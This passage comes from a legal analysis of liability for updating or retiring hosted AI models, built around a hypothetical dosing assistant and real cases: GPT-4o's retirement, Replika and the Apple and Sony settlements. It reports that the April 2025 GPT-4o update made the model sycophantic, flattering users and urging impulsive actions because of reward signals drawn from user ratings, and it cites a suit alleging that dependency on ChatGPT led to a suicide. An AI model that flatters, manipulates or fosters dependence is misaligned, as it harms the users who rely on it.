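On those figures, a reasonable developer should have told the chain about the error within days of confirming it and offered a filter for the affected medicines. Once version B was ready, it should have allowed about a month for testing, then moved the chain's requests to version B or refused them. Claimant 4 was harmed four months after that month would have ended. A jury could well find the developer careless if the judge treats the December answer as something the developer supplied in December. The chain would share the blame if it had received a clear warning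 and done nothing. For a minor fault, such as dosing advice that is correct but hard to follow, a year's notice could be reasonable.

A fixed deadline for everyone could harm some patients, though. Suppose a tenth of dosing questions concern children. Version B's new error then affects 1 in 1,000 answers about children, whereas version A gets 1 in 2,000 of them wrong if its errors are spread evenly. A children's hospital that moved to version B would roughly double its rate of wrong doses. The hospital should be able to keep version A until the developer corrects version B, provided it knows about the old error and has a pharmacist check the doses.

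## Harm done by the update or the retirement itself

Version B reduced the number of wrong doses overall, but it gave some parents a wrong answer where version A would have given the right one. The change caused the resulting injuries, so a duty to withdraw version A would not have prevented them. An update can add a defect, as it did here, or remove a function that people rely on, and a retirement can force people onto a model that does the job less well. Liability depends largely on whether the change injured someone or only made them lose money, a feature or a companion.

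### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated the version in ChatGPT several times without changing its name. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out another update, which reached all users the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

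The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

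| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough complaints and usage data to act. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for about four days, whereas the developer in the worked example took a month to replace version A.

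OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes gave little information about the changes. After the rollback, OpenAI told users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress". It disclosed the testers' doubts and its failure to announce the update only in a longer account, published on 2 May. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

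Someone who was harmed by following the model's advice during those four days could use these accounts as evidence that the fault began and ended on known dates. The testers' doubts would support a negligence claim, although OpenAI could reply that unease about tone is not knowledge of a danger. Causation would be harder to prove. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the earlier version might have given the same advice.

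A claimant can avoid having to show what a particular update changed by blaming the whole model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit similar to those coordinated in San Francisco. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that he became psychologically dependent on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, and that this dependency led to his suicide at 23. They claim defective design and failure to warn of dependency.

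### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. The table combines OpenAI (2026), which announced the withdrawal from ChatGPT, with *Deprecations*, the company's list of API retirements, as it stood in August 2026 and in November.

| Date | What OpenAI withdrew | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, on the launch of GPT-5; restored for paying users within days | Announced at the launch |
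| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, this time for good | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API alias for the version in ChatGPT | 91 days |
| 23 October 2026 | The first API snapshot, of May 2024 | 184 days |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | The API snapshots of August and November 2024 | 92 days |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The last two snapshots will get about three months. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the entry gives no reason.

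API customers could never pin the version of GPT-4o that most users knew by the end. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring ChatGPT's GPT-4o improvements to a dated snapshot, but according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it never released one. The newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024, so the later version disappeared from the API along with its alias.

OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had gained some of its warmth. If 100 million people used ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. A petition objected that the figure understated demand because ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. Studies such as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) have since tested GPT-4o against its replacements.

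The protests used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest and found attachment in about 27% and dependence for work in about 13%. Those posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why committed users objected but can't establish how common the objection was.

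Another petition, to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. More than thirty people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 28 February. A coalition later asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version or at least promise not to delete them.

Businesses had different complaints. A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was built on, and in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers objected to losing models that had taken them a long time to fine-tune. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, which replaces the snapshots ending in January, can be slower and more expensive for some tasks and can break older software.

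### Companion chatbots

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion chatbot app that acts as a friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning them. Many users complained that their companion's whole personality had changed.

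*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts on Reddit's Replika forums from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. People who post on such forums are not typical users, and the posts show distress, not diagnosed illness. But when two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

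The researchers also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, against 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. Offering a return to the old companion reduced the score to 39. In another experiment, users who read about an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language scored 21, against 14 for no change. Luka offered its earlier users a return to the old version after seven weeks.

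Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Jaime Banks found deep grief among users who knew the chatbot was not a person. The review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes distress and isolation after server shutdowns, memory wipes and new content filters.

American negligence law rarely compensates distress without physical injury. Courts made exceptions for telegraph companies that wrongly reported a death and undertakers who mishandled a body, because carelessness in that work is especially likely to cause serious distress. A companion app user could argue the same about a company that sells closeness and then withdraws it without warning. The company would reply that the user chose a service that the company could end at any time. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised,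 so a diagnosed depression could qualify but ordinary grief would not. The claimant would still have to show that the changed companion was defective.

Liability for users' grief alone would give companies a reason to keep a harmful companion running, so it makes more sense to examine how they withdraw it. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on China's Weibo about the closure of an AI agent, observes that an announcement gives users time to save information and plan a move. When Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature the same day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters, according to Sixth Tone. Both companies could say that the rules forced the withdrawal, but Alibaba would find it harder to explain why it gave users no time.

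### The economic loss rule

People who lose only money or a function face a further obstacle in the economic loss rule, which generally bars a buyer from suing in tort when a product harms only itself or the buyer's finances. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where ships' turbines malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that companies can bargain over the risk that a product will not work, so contract law should deal with it. Most states have a similar rule for ordinary products.

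The rule for recovering lost money depends on the kind of harm that came first. A patient who takes a wrong dose and misses a month of work can recover the lost wages because they follow from an injury. A pharmacy chain that spends $40,000 retesting its app after version A is retired has suffered only a financial loss, so it must rely on its contract to recover the money.

| Harm caused by the change | Example | Claims that fit |
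|---|---|---|
| Injury | A child takes a wrong dose from version B | Strict liability and negligence; the 2024 directive in the EU |
| Psychiatric illness without physical injury | Depression after a companion changes | Negligence in narrow cases; the EU directive if the illness is medically recognised |
| Lost money | A chain pays to retest its app | Contract |
| Lost function | A subscriber can no longer choose GPT-4o | Contract and consumer protection law |
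| Destroyed data | A company deletes a user's saved characters | Contract; possibly the EU directive, if the data had no professional use |

Fraud can be an exception to the rule. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a party to a contract can sue the other for fraudulent concealment if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract and the conduct exposes the plaintiff to a risk beyond what the parties reasonably contemplated. A silent update could meet that test if the developer knew the new version was dangerous. An ordinary loss of quality probably would not, because users expect hosted models to change.

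### Apple's batteries and Sony's "Other OS"

No court appears to have decided whether a developer owes users money for retiring a model. Two American cases about devices come closest.

In January 2017 Apple released iPhone software that slowed phones with worn batteries at moments of heavy use to stop them from shutting down unexpectedly. Apple did not make this clear to owners until December, after a software developer had published speed measurements. Some owners had bought new phones when a replacement battery, which cost $79 before Apple cut the price to $29, would have restored their old phone's speed. They sued under consumer protection and computer-misuse laws, among others. Apple denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million, and claimants eventually received about $92 per phone. Apple paid another $113 million to settle with a group of states, and French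 authorities fined it €25 million for not informing customers.

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature called "Other OS", which let owners install Linux. In April 2010 it released an update that removed the feature, citing security. Owners could decline the update but then lost access to Sony's online gaming network. Owners sued, and in 2011 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit because he thought they had not stated a legal claim, though he accepted that their frustration was genuine. In 2014 an appeals court revived the consumer protection claims, which relied on how Sony had advertised the console. Sony settled for $3.75 million in 2018, and owners could claim up to $65 each.

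Both companies settled, so neither case produced a final ruling on liability, but the cases still suggest which AI claims are strongest. A Replika user who bought a lifetime subscription for $299.99 in January 2023 resembles a PlayStation owner who paid for a feature the company later removed. A monthly ChatGPT subscriber probably has a weaker claim, because they can cancel and lose little. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* concludes that the law barely addresses companions that disclose that they are artificial and perform as promoted. Replika's slogan, "Always here to listen and talk", would help a user argue that the changed companion did not perform as promoted.

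Developers' terms usually reserve the right to change or end a service. To hold OpenAI to its six-month notice period, a business would need to show that the policy is part of its contract or that it reasonably relied on the promise.

EU consumers have a clearer right under the 2019 Digital Content Directive, which also covers many free services that collect personal data. A company may change a continuing digital service if the contract states a valid reason for the change, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's use of the service, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel free of charge. The consumer cannot cancel under this rule if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. This exception would give companies a reason to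 offer the choice that Replika's earlier users got. The remedy is usually a partial refund, so it does little for someone who values a particular model more than the subscription price.

### Whether a net improvement excuses a new defect

Version A would probably have given claimant 3 the correct dose for a child. The developer can point out that it could not have cut wrong answers from 50 a day to 15 without replacing the model. It can also argue that if a court punishes such a change, developers will leave known errors in place.

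The law on vaccines offers the developer some support. The Second Restatement treats some products as unavoidably unsafe, and many courts apply this to a vaccine that protects many people and injures a few. This shields the maker from strict liability, but only if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave a proper warning. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 verdict for a child who contracted polio after taking an oral vaccine, because the manufacturer had not taken steps to see that her parents received a warning. Version B's error was avoidable, and nobody warned claimant 3.

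Claimant 3 can also dispute that version B was an improvement for children. On the assumptions used for the children's hospital, the switch raised the assistant's wrong answers about children from 5 a day to 10 or 11. A court could also consider alternative designs other than version A. The developer could have sent questions about adults to version B and questions about children to version A, which would have produced about 9.5 wrong answers a day instead of 15.

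The developer would answer that it did not know about the new error, but testing version B on 3,000 questions about children would have given it a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. With 3,000 questions about patients of all ages, the chance would have been only 26%. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 had a similar gap, because overall results were good but no test measured the fault.

Whether liability discourages better versions depends on whether the developer also pays for the old version's errors. Suppose, as before, that 1 wrong answer in 100 leads to an injury costing $20,000. Version A's errors then cost the developer $10,000 a day and version B's cost $3,000, so switching to B saves $7,000 a day even with full liability for B's new error. If a court would not hold the developer liable for version A's errors, keeping A costs the developer nothing, while B's new error costs it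 $2,000 a day. The developer then has a reason not to switch, but holding it liable for A's errors too would remove that reason.

The overall improvement is a good defence to a claim that the developer was careless to replace version A, and a good argument against punitive damages. But it is a poor defence to claimant 3's claim, which concerns an error that a test on children's doses would probably have found.

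### Whether silence matters

Claimant 3 could also sue over the lack of notice of the switch, but would have trouble proving that a notice would have prevented the injury. On 1 July the developer did not know about the error in children's doses. An honest notice might have told users that the new version made fewer dosing mistakes, which would have given claimant 3 no reason to check the dose and might even have made them trust the model more.

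Claimant 3 would need to argue for a different notice, such as one disclosing that the developer had not tested children's doses separately. Ferrario and Hatherley's concern about outdated experience supports this argument. A parent who had checked version A's answers against the packaging a dozen times and always found them right might reasonably have stopped checking. After 1 July that experience was no longer a reliable guide, and only the developer knew. The developer would reply that few people read update notices and fewer would act on one, and a jury might well agree.

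A company's failure to disclose an update matters more when the concealment itself causes the loss. For example, an iPhone owner who knew why the phone had slowed could have bought a new battery instead of a new phone. In the EU, a company that makes a significant change to a consumer service without notice breaches its duty even if nobody is injured, though compensation still requires a loss.

Notice of an update also matters more when users cannot see the fault. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery of April 2025 within days, although OpenAI had not announced the update, and their complaints helped to end it. Complaints are a poor safeguard against wrong doses, because users cannot easily tell them from correct ones. A hospital that used the assistant's alias and learned of the switch on 1 July might have tested children's doses that week and reported the error before 10 July. Claimant 3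 could argue that the developer's silence prevented this, but would have to persuade a court that some hospital would have run the test in time and that the developer would have acted on the result within days.

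## Judging an old version by later knowledge

If the four claimants' suits reach trial in 2030, the jury will know that version A misstated doses, and by then most models may answer such questions correctly. The jury will still have to judge version A as the developer launched it in March 2027. The state-of-the-art defence limits how far later knowledge can count against an older product. A seller that raises it argues that, with the knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the danger, or nobody could have avoided it.

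Lawyers use the phrase for three separate arguments.

| Argument | What the seller tries to show | Version A's dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was unknowable | No research or test available at the time would have revealed it | Weak if the tests of 1 June used methods that existed in March |
| No safer design was feasible | Nobody could have made the product safer and kept it useful | Possible for the weights, but the developer could have added a filter or sent users to a pharmacist |
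| The seller followed industry custom | Competitors designed and tested their products the same way | Some help against a negligence claim, but rarely decisive |

Industry custom is the weakest argument because a whole industry can be careless. Even if no developer in 2027 tested its health assistant on each medicine individually, a jury could find that they all should have.

In some states the claimant must prove these points from the outset. According to McConnell (2023), who writes for the Drug and Device Law blog, a claimant alleging a design defect in New York must prove that the maker knew the design was potentially dangerous and that a safer one was available and feasible. McConnell was discussing a case about MIRAgel, an eye implant that could swell five or more years after surgery.

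### Dangers that nobody could have known

American courts have debated unknowable dangers mostly in failure-to-warn cases. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered six suits by asbestos workers and their survivors, some alleging exposure as far back as the 1930s. The companies said that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos dust endangered only textile mill workers, who breathed far more of it than insulation workers. The court assumed this was true and still refused to allow the defence that the danger was unknowable.

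The judges reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, not the seller's conduct. In their view, a warning, like a seat belt, makes a product safer at almost no cost, and a product without one is less safe whether or not the seller could have known to add it. They preferred spreading the cost of injuries among everyone who makes and buys a product to leaving it with the victims. They also doubted that jurors could decide what scientists might have discovered in a given year, a question that would require experts in the history of science.

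Another of their reasons applies especially well to AI. The state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, though the companies treated it as outside their control. Independent scientists could study asbestos without the manufacturers' help, but almost nobody outside the developer can test a snapshot before its release, so what people know about its faults at that point is mostly what the developer has chosen to find out.

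The asbestos ruling drew heavy criticism, and two years later the New Jersey Supreme Court limited it to the circumstances of that case in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, said he had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. Her teeth turned grey. The manufacturer argued that it had not known of this side effect. The court now agreed that warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". In *Becker v. Baron Bros* (1994), it also reversed a lower court that had treated every asbestos product sold without a warning as automatically defective.

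Feldman won a new trial under rules that would help people harmed by AI models. The judges held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them, at least in matters of public health, to look for information about how people use their products. Complaints from doctors or consumers can be enough to require a warning. The manufacturer must also prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it usually knows the subject best and often does the testing.

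The judges also found that the trial court had wrongly measured the manufacturer's knowledge as of 1960, when Feldman first took Declomycin. In November 1962 the manufacturer proposed to the FDA that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about tooth discoloration. The agency left Declomycin out for lack of specific evidence, eight doctors complained in 1963, and the warning appeared that December. Since the company knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning, it was responsible at least for the further staining in 1963. On this reasoning, each answer from a snapshot would be judged by what the developer knew when the snapshot gave it, not by what it knew at launch.

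In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), an electrician claimed that asbestos at a naval shipyard had damaged his lungs, and the California Supreme Court allowed manufacturers to present evidence that a risk was unknowable. Under the court's rule, a seller is strictly liable for not warning of a risk that was known or knowable by the best scientific knowledge available when it made and distributed the product, even if the seller acted reasonably. A company whose tests show no danger may therefore escape a negligence claim but still lose under strict liability if other scientists had found one. An AI developer whose internal tests missed an error could lose in the same way if outside researchers had already published it.

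One of the judges, Allen Broussard, added that this evidence might be irrelevant when a claimant relies only on what ordinary consumers expect of a design. That claimant would argue that people expect a health assistant to give correct doses, whatever its maker could have known. The developer would point to its notice that the assistant can make mistakes, and the jury would have to decide whether a general notice lowers people's expectations about doses.

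Until 1998, Massachusetts law presumed that sellers knew every risk. The state's Supreme Judicial Court abandoned that presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.*, quoting a count that listed Massachusetts as one of only four states still using it. The court reasoned that the law should encourage conduct that people can actually perform. Since then, a seller in Massachusetts has not been liable for failing to warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing before marketing could not have revealed.

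The change did not help the manufacturer in that case, because the jury had also found it negligent. Florence Vassallo received silicone breast implants in 1977, and one ruptured. The company had received 129 complaints of ruptured implants in 1976. Its gel had passed seven-day and thirty-day safety tests but failed a ninety-day test, and nothing in the record showed that the company repeated that test. A developer that stops testing after a bad result, or reports only the shorter tests, would be in a similar position.

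### What counts as knowledge in the European Union

EU law confines the defence to dangers that nobody could have discovered. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission complained to the European Court of Justice that Britain had weakened the 1985 directive. The British statute let a producer escape liability if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect, which the Commission thought turned strict liability into negligence.

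The judges dismissed the complaint because no British court had yet interpreted the statute in that way, but they set a demanding test for the defence. The producer must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. Industry practice and the producer's actual knowledge are irrelevant. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible, and the judges left national courts to decide what that means. A developer would normally have access to a published study of dosing errors, but not to a rival's unpublished test results.

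The English High Court applied the defence strictly in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), brought by people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, the judge held that the defence did not apply because the risk of infected blood was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. He also rejected the argument that the court should consider whether the risk was avoidable when deciding if the blood was defective.

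Language models are well known to state false things confidently, so a claimant could argue that the defence is already unavailable for wrong doses, even if the developer could not have predicted the particular answer. This argument is good for a random error that could appear in any answer about medicine, but weaker for a fault peculiar to one snapshot, such as version B's tendency to misstate children's doses. If general awareness that models make mistakes were enough to rule out the defence, developers could hardly ever use it.

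The 2024 directive keeps the defence in Article 11(1)(e) but extends the period for which knowledge is relevant. The 1985 directive referred to knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new text refers to knowledge at that time "or during the period" in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Suppose researchers publish a new testing method in September 2027 that reveals a fault in version A no earlier method could have found, and the fault injures someone in October. Under the old directive, the developer could defend itself by relying on what was known in March. Under the new one, the injured person can answer that the developer still controlled version A and could have discovered the fault.

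The wording leaves two doubts. First, it joins launch and the period of control with "or", so a developer might claim it need only prove that the fault was undiscoverable at launch. That would defeat the purpose of adding the period of control, which sits alongside a rule that lets courts judge defects up to the end of the manufacturer's control. Second, somebody might have been injured in August, a month before the new method appeared. Read literally, the defence would fail here too, since science could reveal the fault at some point during the developer's control. A court should probably consider only what could be known by the date of the injury, because otherwise the developer would be liable for a fault that nobody could have discovered in time.

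Software makers can still use the defence that nobody could have discovered the fault, because Article 11(2) only stops them from arguing that a defect arose after launch.

Whether a manufacturer can use the development risk defence may also depend on the country. Under Article 18, member states can keep existing rules that deny the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive, and Spain excluded it for medicines and food. A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, and the exclusion must be in the public interest and proportionate to its aim. The state must send the proposal to the Commission and then wait up to six months for an opinion. A government could use this route for AI systems that give medical advice, although the exclusion would matter only for faults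 that were undiscoverable.

### When a developer could have discovered the error

Few faults in a language model are unknowable in the sense the asbestos companies meant. Anyone with access can ask the model questions and check its answers as often as they like. But the developer might not have asked a question that revealed the fault.

Version A got 1 dosing answer in 2,000 wrong, so a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions would have had only a 39% chance of producing a wrong answer. The developer would have needed 6,000 questions for a 95% chance. If it had instead checked 200 live answers a day from launch, it would have reached 6,000 on 30 March, eleven days before claimant 1's injury.

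Even one wrong answer among 6,000 would have shown the developer which topic to test further, though it might look like a fluke. Suppose, as before, that the errors all concern medicines that account for 2% of questions. Version A then gets 1 in 40 answers about those medicines wrong, so asking 120 more questions about them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one more error.

This calculation makes the fault look easier to find than it was, because the developer did not know in March which fault to look for. It might have spent the same effort testing for dangerous drug combinations or bad advice in pregnancy. But a company selling an assistant that answers 100,000 dosing questions a day can hardly say that it did not expect wrong doses to be a danger.

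User reports would probably have come too late for claimant 1. By 10 April version A had given 2,000 wrong answers. If 1 in 100 of those answers caused an injury and one injured person in ten complained, the developer would have received about two reports by then and four or five by June. In Vassallo's case, the judge let the jurors see complaints only as evidence of what the company had been told, not as proof that each complaint was true. Even two reports could therefore help show that the developer should have started testing.

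Published research raises a harder problem, because scientists usually study models that are already public. A paper from January 2027 could not have covered version A, but it might have shown that the developer's previous model misstated the same doses. The experts in Feldman's case had a similar dispute. Articles from the late 1950s described related drugs accumulating in the bones and teeth of animals, and staining the teeth of patients who took massive doses. Her expert thought the company should have started to investigate in 1956. The company's expert replied that the studies did not concern ordinary patients, and that nobody could have been sure without controlled studies. An AI developer can resolve such a doubt much faster than a drug company can, by running the researchers' questions on its new model.

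Claimant 1 needs more of this under some rules than under others. The table applies if the court treats the assistant as a product and the claim is about a missing warning or, in the EU, a defect.

| Rule | What decides claimant 1's case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The 1982 New Jersey asbestos ruling, if a court applied it to AI | Nothing about the developer's knowledge | Defence unavailable |
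| New Jersey since 1984 | Whether the developer can prove that the information was not reasonably obtainable | Defence probably fails |
| California | Whether the best science of the time could have revealed the risk | Defence probably fails |
| Massachusetts | Whether reasonable testing before launch would have found the error | Open, and dependent on how many questions a careful developer would have tested |
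| EU | Whether the developer can prove that no accessible knowledge would have revealed the error | Defence very likely fails |

The differences matter more for obscure faults. Suppose version A misstated a dose only when a user mixed two languages in one question. A developer in Massachusetts could plausibly say that no reasonable test would have included such questions. In the EU, the same developer would have to show that nobody could have discovered the fault, which is much harder when a single question would reveal it.

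Claimant 2 needs none of these arguments, because by 20 June the developer had known of the error for 19 days and cannot call the danger unknowable. The developer could still argue that no better model was ready, but that excuses only its failure to provide version B, since it could have issued a warning or added a filter in early June.

The defence is most likely to succeed for harms that appear only after months of use. No test before launch can fully show what a year of daily conversations with a companion chatbot does to a lonely person, just as a short trial could not show that an eye implant would swell after five years. But the developer keeps learning from users while the model runs, so the defence should weaken over time.

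### Whether a better version proves the old one defective

If version B makes a tenth of the errors version A made, claimants will want to present the improvement as proof that version A was badly made. Under Article 7(3) of the EU directive, a court cannot find a product defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, expressly including an update or upgrade, was already on the market or was released later.

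The words "sole reason" still allow a claimant to use the successor alongside other evidence. If most health assistants made no more errors than version B by December 2027, people could reasonably expect more from an assistant that still ran on version A. A court can take that into account because the developer kept control until then. The successor is much less useful to Claimant 1, who was injured in April, because it did not exist until July.

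In the United States, a claimant may be unable to mention the successor at all. Rule 407, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars a party from proving negligence, a defect or the need for a warning with evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely. A court may admit that evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, showing that a precaution was feasible. The rule aims mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. The EU directive has no such exclusion, but it limits what a court can conclude from the better version.

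According to the committee note to the 1997 amendment, printed in *Rule 407*, the rule's exclusion does not cover a measure taken before the injury, even if the measure came after the product's design or manufacture.

Claimants 1 and 2 therefore cannot use the switch of 1 July as proof of a defect, because it came after their injuries. Their lawyers can probably still obtain records of it before trial. If the developer testifies that nobody could have reduced the error, the lawyers can show the jury that the developer did so within weeks. Claimant 4 was injured in December, after the switch, and can use it freely. If the developer corrects the error in children's doses in August, claimant 3 cannot use the correction to prove that version B was defective in July.

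It is less clear whether the tests of 1 June count as a measure. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, points out that the phrase "subsequent remedial measures" appears only in the rule's title, and that courts have interpreted the rule differently because its text does not define which measures it covers. The rule is probably better read as excluding tests, since they reveal a danger without reducing it. On that reading, Claimant 1 could show the jury the June results, but not the switch that followed.

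McQuillan also argues that the rule should not protect a measure merely because it came later. This matters for AI developers, which replace models every few months to cut costs or add features. If every later snapshot counted as a safety measure, the rule could exclude evidence of most of what happened to a model after an injury, including changes unrelated to safety.

### Whether using fixes as evidence discourages them

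California lets claimants use evidence of later safety measures in strict liability cases. According to *Strict Liability Cases*, the state's highest court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* that a large company worried about its reputation and future lawsuits would make a repair even if claimants could use it as evidence. In Minnesota, a committee comment published by the Legislature cites a 1987 decision that rejected *Ault*, and the comment extends the exclusion of such evidence to claims about missing warnings. Federal courts normally apply Rule 407 even when the claim arises under California law, so a developer facing trial in California has a reason to prefer federal court.

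The California court's reasoning suits a product that is still causing harm. By 1 July version A had given 6,100 wrong answers. If 1 in 100 led to an injury costing $20,000, as assumed earlier, the past injuries cost $1.22 million. Suppose that letting juries hear about the switch makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to lose each of those claims, which adds $122,000 to its expected costs. Switching also prevents injuries that would cost $7,000 a day. If the developer expects to pay for half of these, it saves $3,500 a day and recovers the extra cost in about five weeks, so a developer that planned to keep the assistant running for a year would switch.

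If the developer plans to retire version A within a month, or doubts that it will ever have to pay for new injuries, however, the fear of creating evidence could lead it to leave the error uncorrected.

A bigger concern for AI is that developers can hide fixes. A manufacturer cannot easily hide a guard it adds to a machine, but a developer can correct a dosing error inside a general update, describe the update as a quality improvement, and keep few records of why it made the change. If claimants can use fixes as evidence, developers have a reason to hide them. Rule 407 removes some of that incentive by limiting such evidence, but it protects silent fixes as fully as open ones.

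Courts or legislatures could protect a fix only if the developer promptly discloses the snapshot's name, the date and the danger. A developer that told its users about the dosing error on 1 July could then keep the switch out of evidence in cases about earlier injuries, while one that changed the alias silently could not. Disclosure would deprive Claimants 1 and 2 of a piece of evidence, but it would warn anyone still following version A's advice that the advice might be wrong. Developers would object that they often can't tell which part of an update removed a fault. They could still disclose which faults they had found and whether the new version showed them.

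### The model bill's rule on the state of the art

Under section 7(a) of the Future of Life Institute's model bill, courts would apply each state's existing tests for defects, together with a list of factors, and would judge the developer by the state of the art on the date it acted. That date suits hosted models better than the date of sale. A court would judge the launch by what was known in March 2027 and the failure to act in June by what was known in June.

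Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer whose model "fell short of the practices" in the next three subsections. Those subsections cover human control over the model, safety and security measures, and testing before release. The practices include testing in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use the model, monitoring after release, and re-testing after fine-tuning or a change in how the developer deploys the model. The developer in the example tested version B without checking children's doses separately. Even if its competitors also skipped that check, a jury could count the omission against it.

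The bill does not define "state of the art", and the effect of section 7(a) depends on which meaning a court chooses. If the phrase means industry custom, the section changes little, since following custom is rarely a complete defense. If it means what anyone could have known, a developer with poor testing might be liable for a fault that no test would have found. A claimant would still have to connect the poor testing to the injury. In Vassallo's case, the manufacturer cited an earlier Massachusetts decision under which a failure to test is relevant only if the test would have produced useful information. Legislators who adopt the bill could write that condition into section 7(d), which covers testing.

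Claims about missing warnings would change less, because section 7(e) still requires that the developer knew or should have known of the risk. For design claims, however, section 4(b) treats a harmful output as the product of the model whether or not anybody foresaw that output. A developer therefore could not defend version A by saying that nobody expected it to misstate the dose of one particular drug. The developer would have to argue about how carefully it had tested the model's dosing answers as a whole.

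## Proving a case after the version has been retired

When the four claimants sue in March 2029, version A has been out of service for thirteen months. Each must show which configuration (the snapshot together with the system prompt, filters and other software around it) produced the wrong answer, that the configuration was defective, and that the defect caused their injury. Retirement makes some of the evidence much harder to obtain.

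| What the claimant must show | Evidence that can outlast retirement | Evidence that retirement can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration answered | A saved answer with its date; the developer's and deployer's records | Responses from the live service that carry a version identifier |
| That it was defective | The developer's tests, complaints, published studies | New tests by the claimant's expert |
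| That the defect caused the harm | The conversation, medical records | Tests of what the model would have answered to a different question or with a filter switched on |

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) explains why a stored record cannot replace the model. A record can preserve what a model answered, but not how it would have answered a question it was never asked. Suppose the developer argues that claimant 2 caused the wrong dose by wording the question badly. The claimant's expert could test that by asking version A the same question in plainer words, but only if somebody can still run it.

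### Short model lives and long time limits

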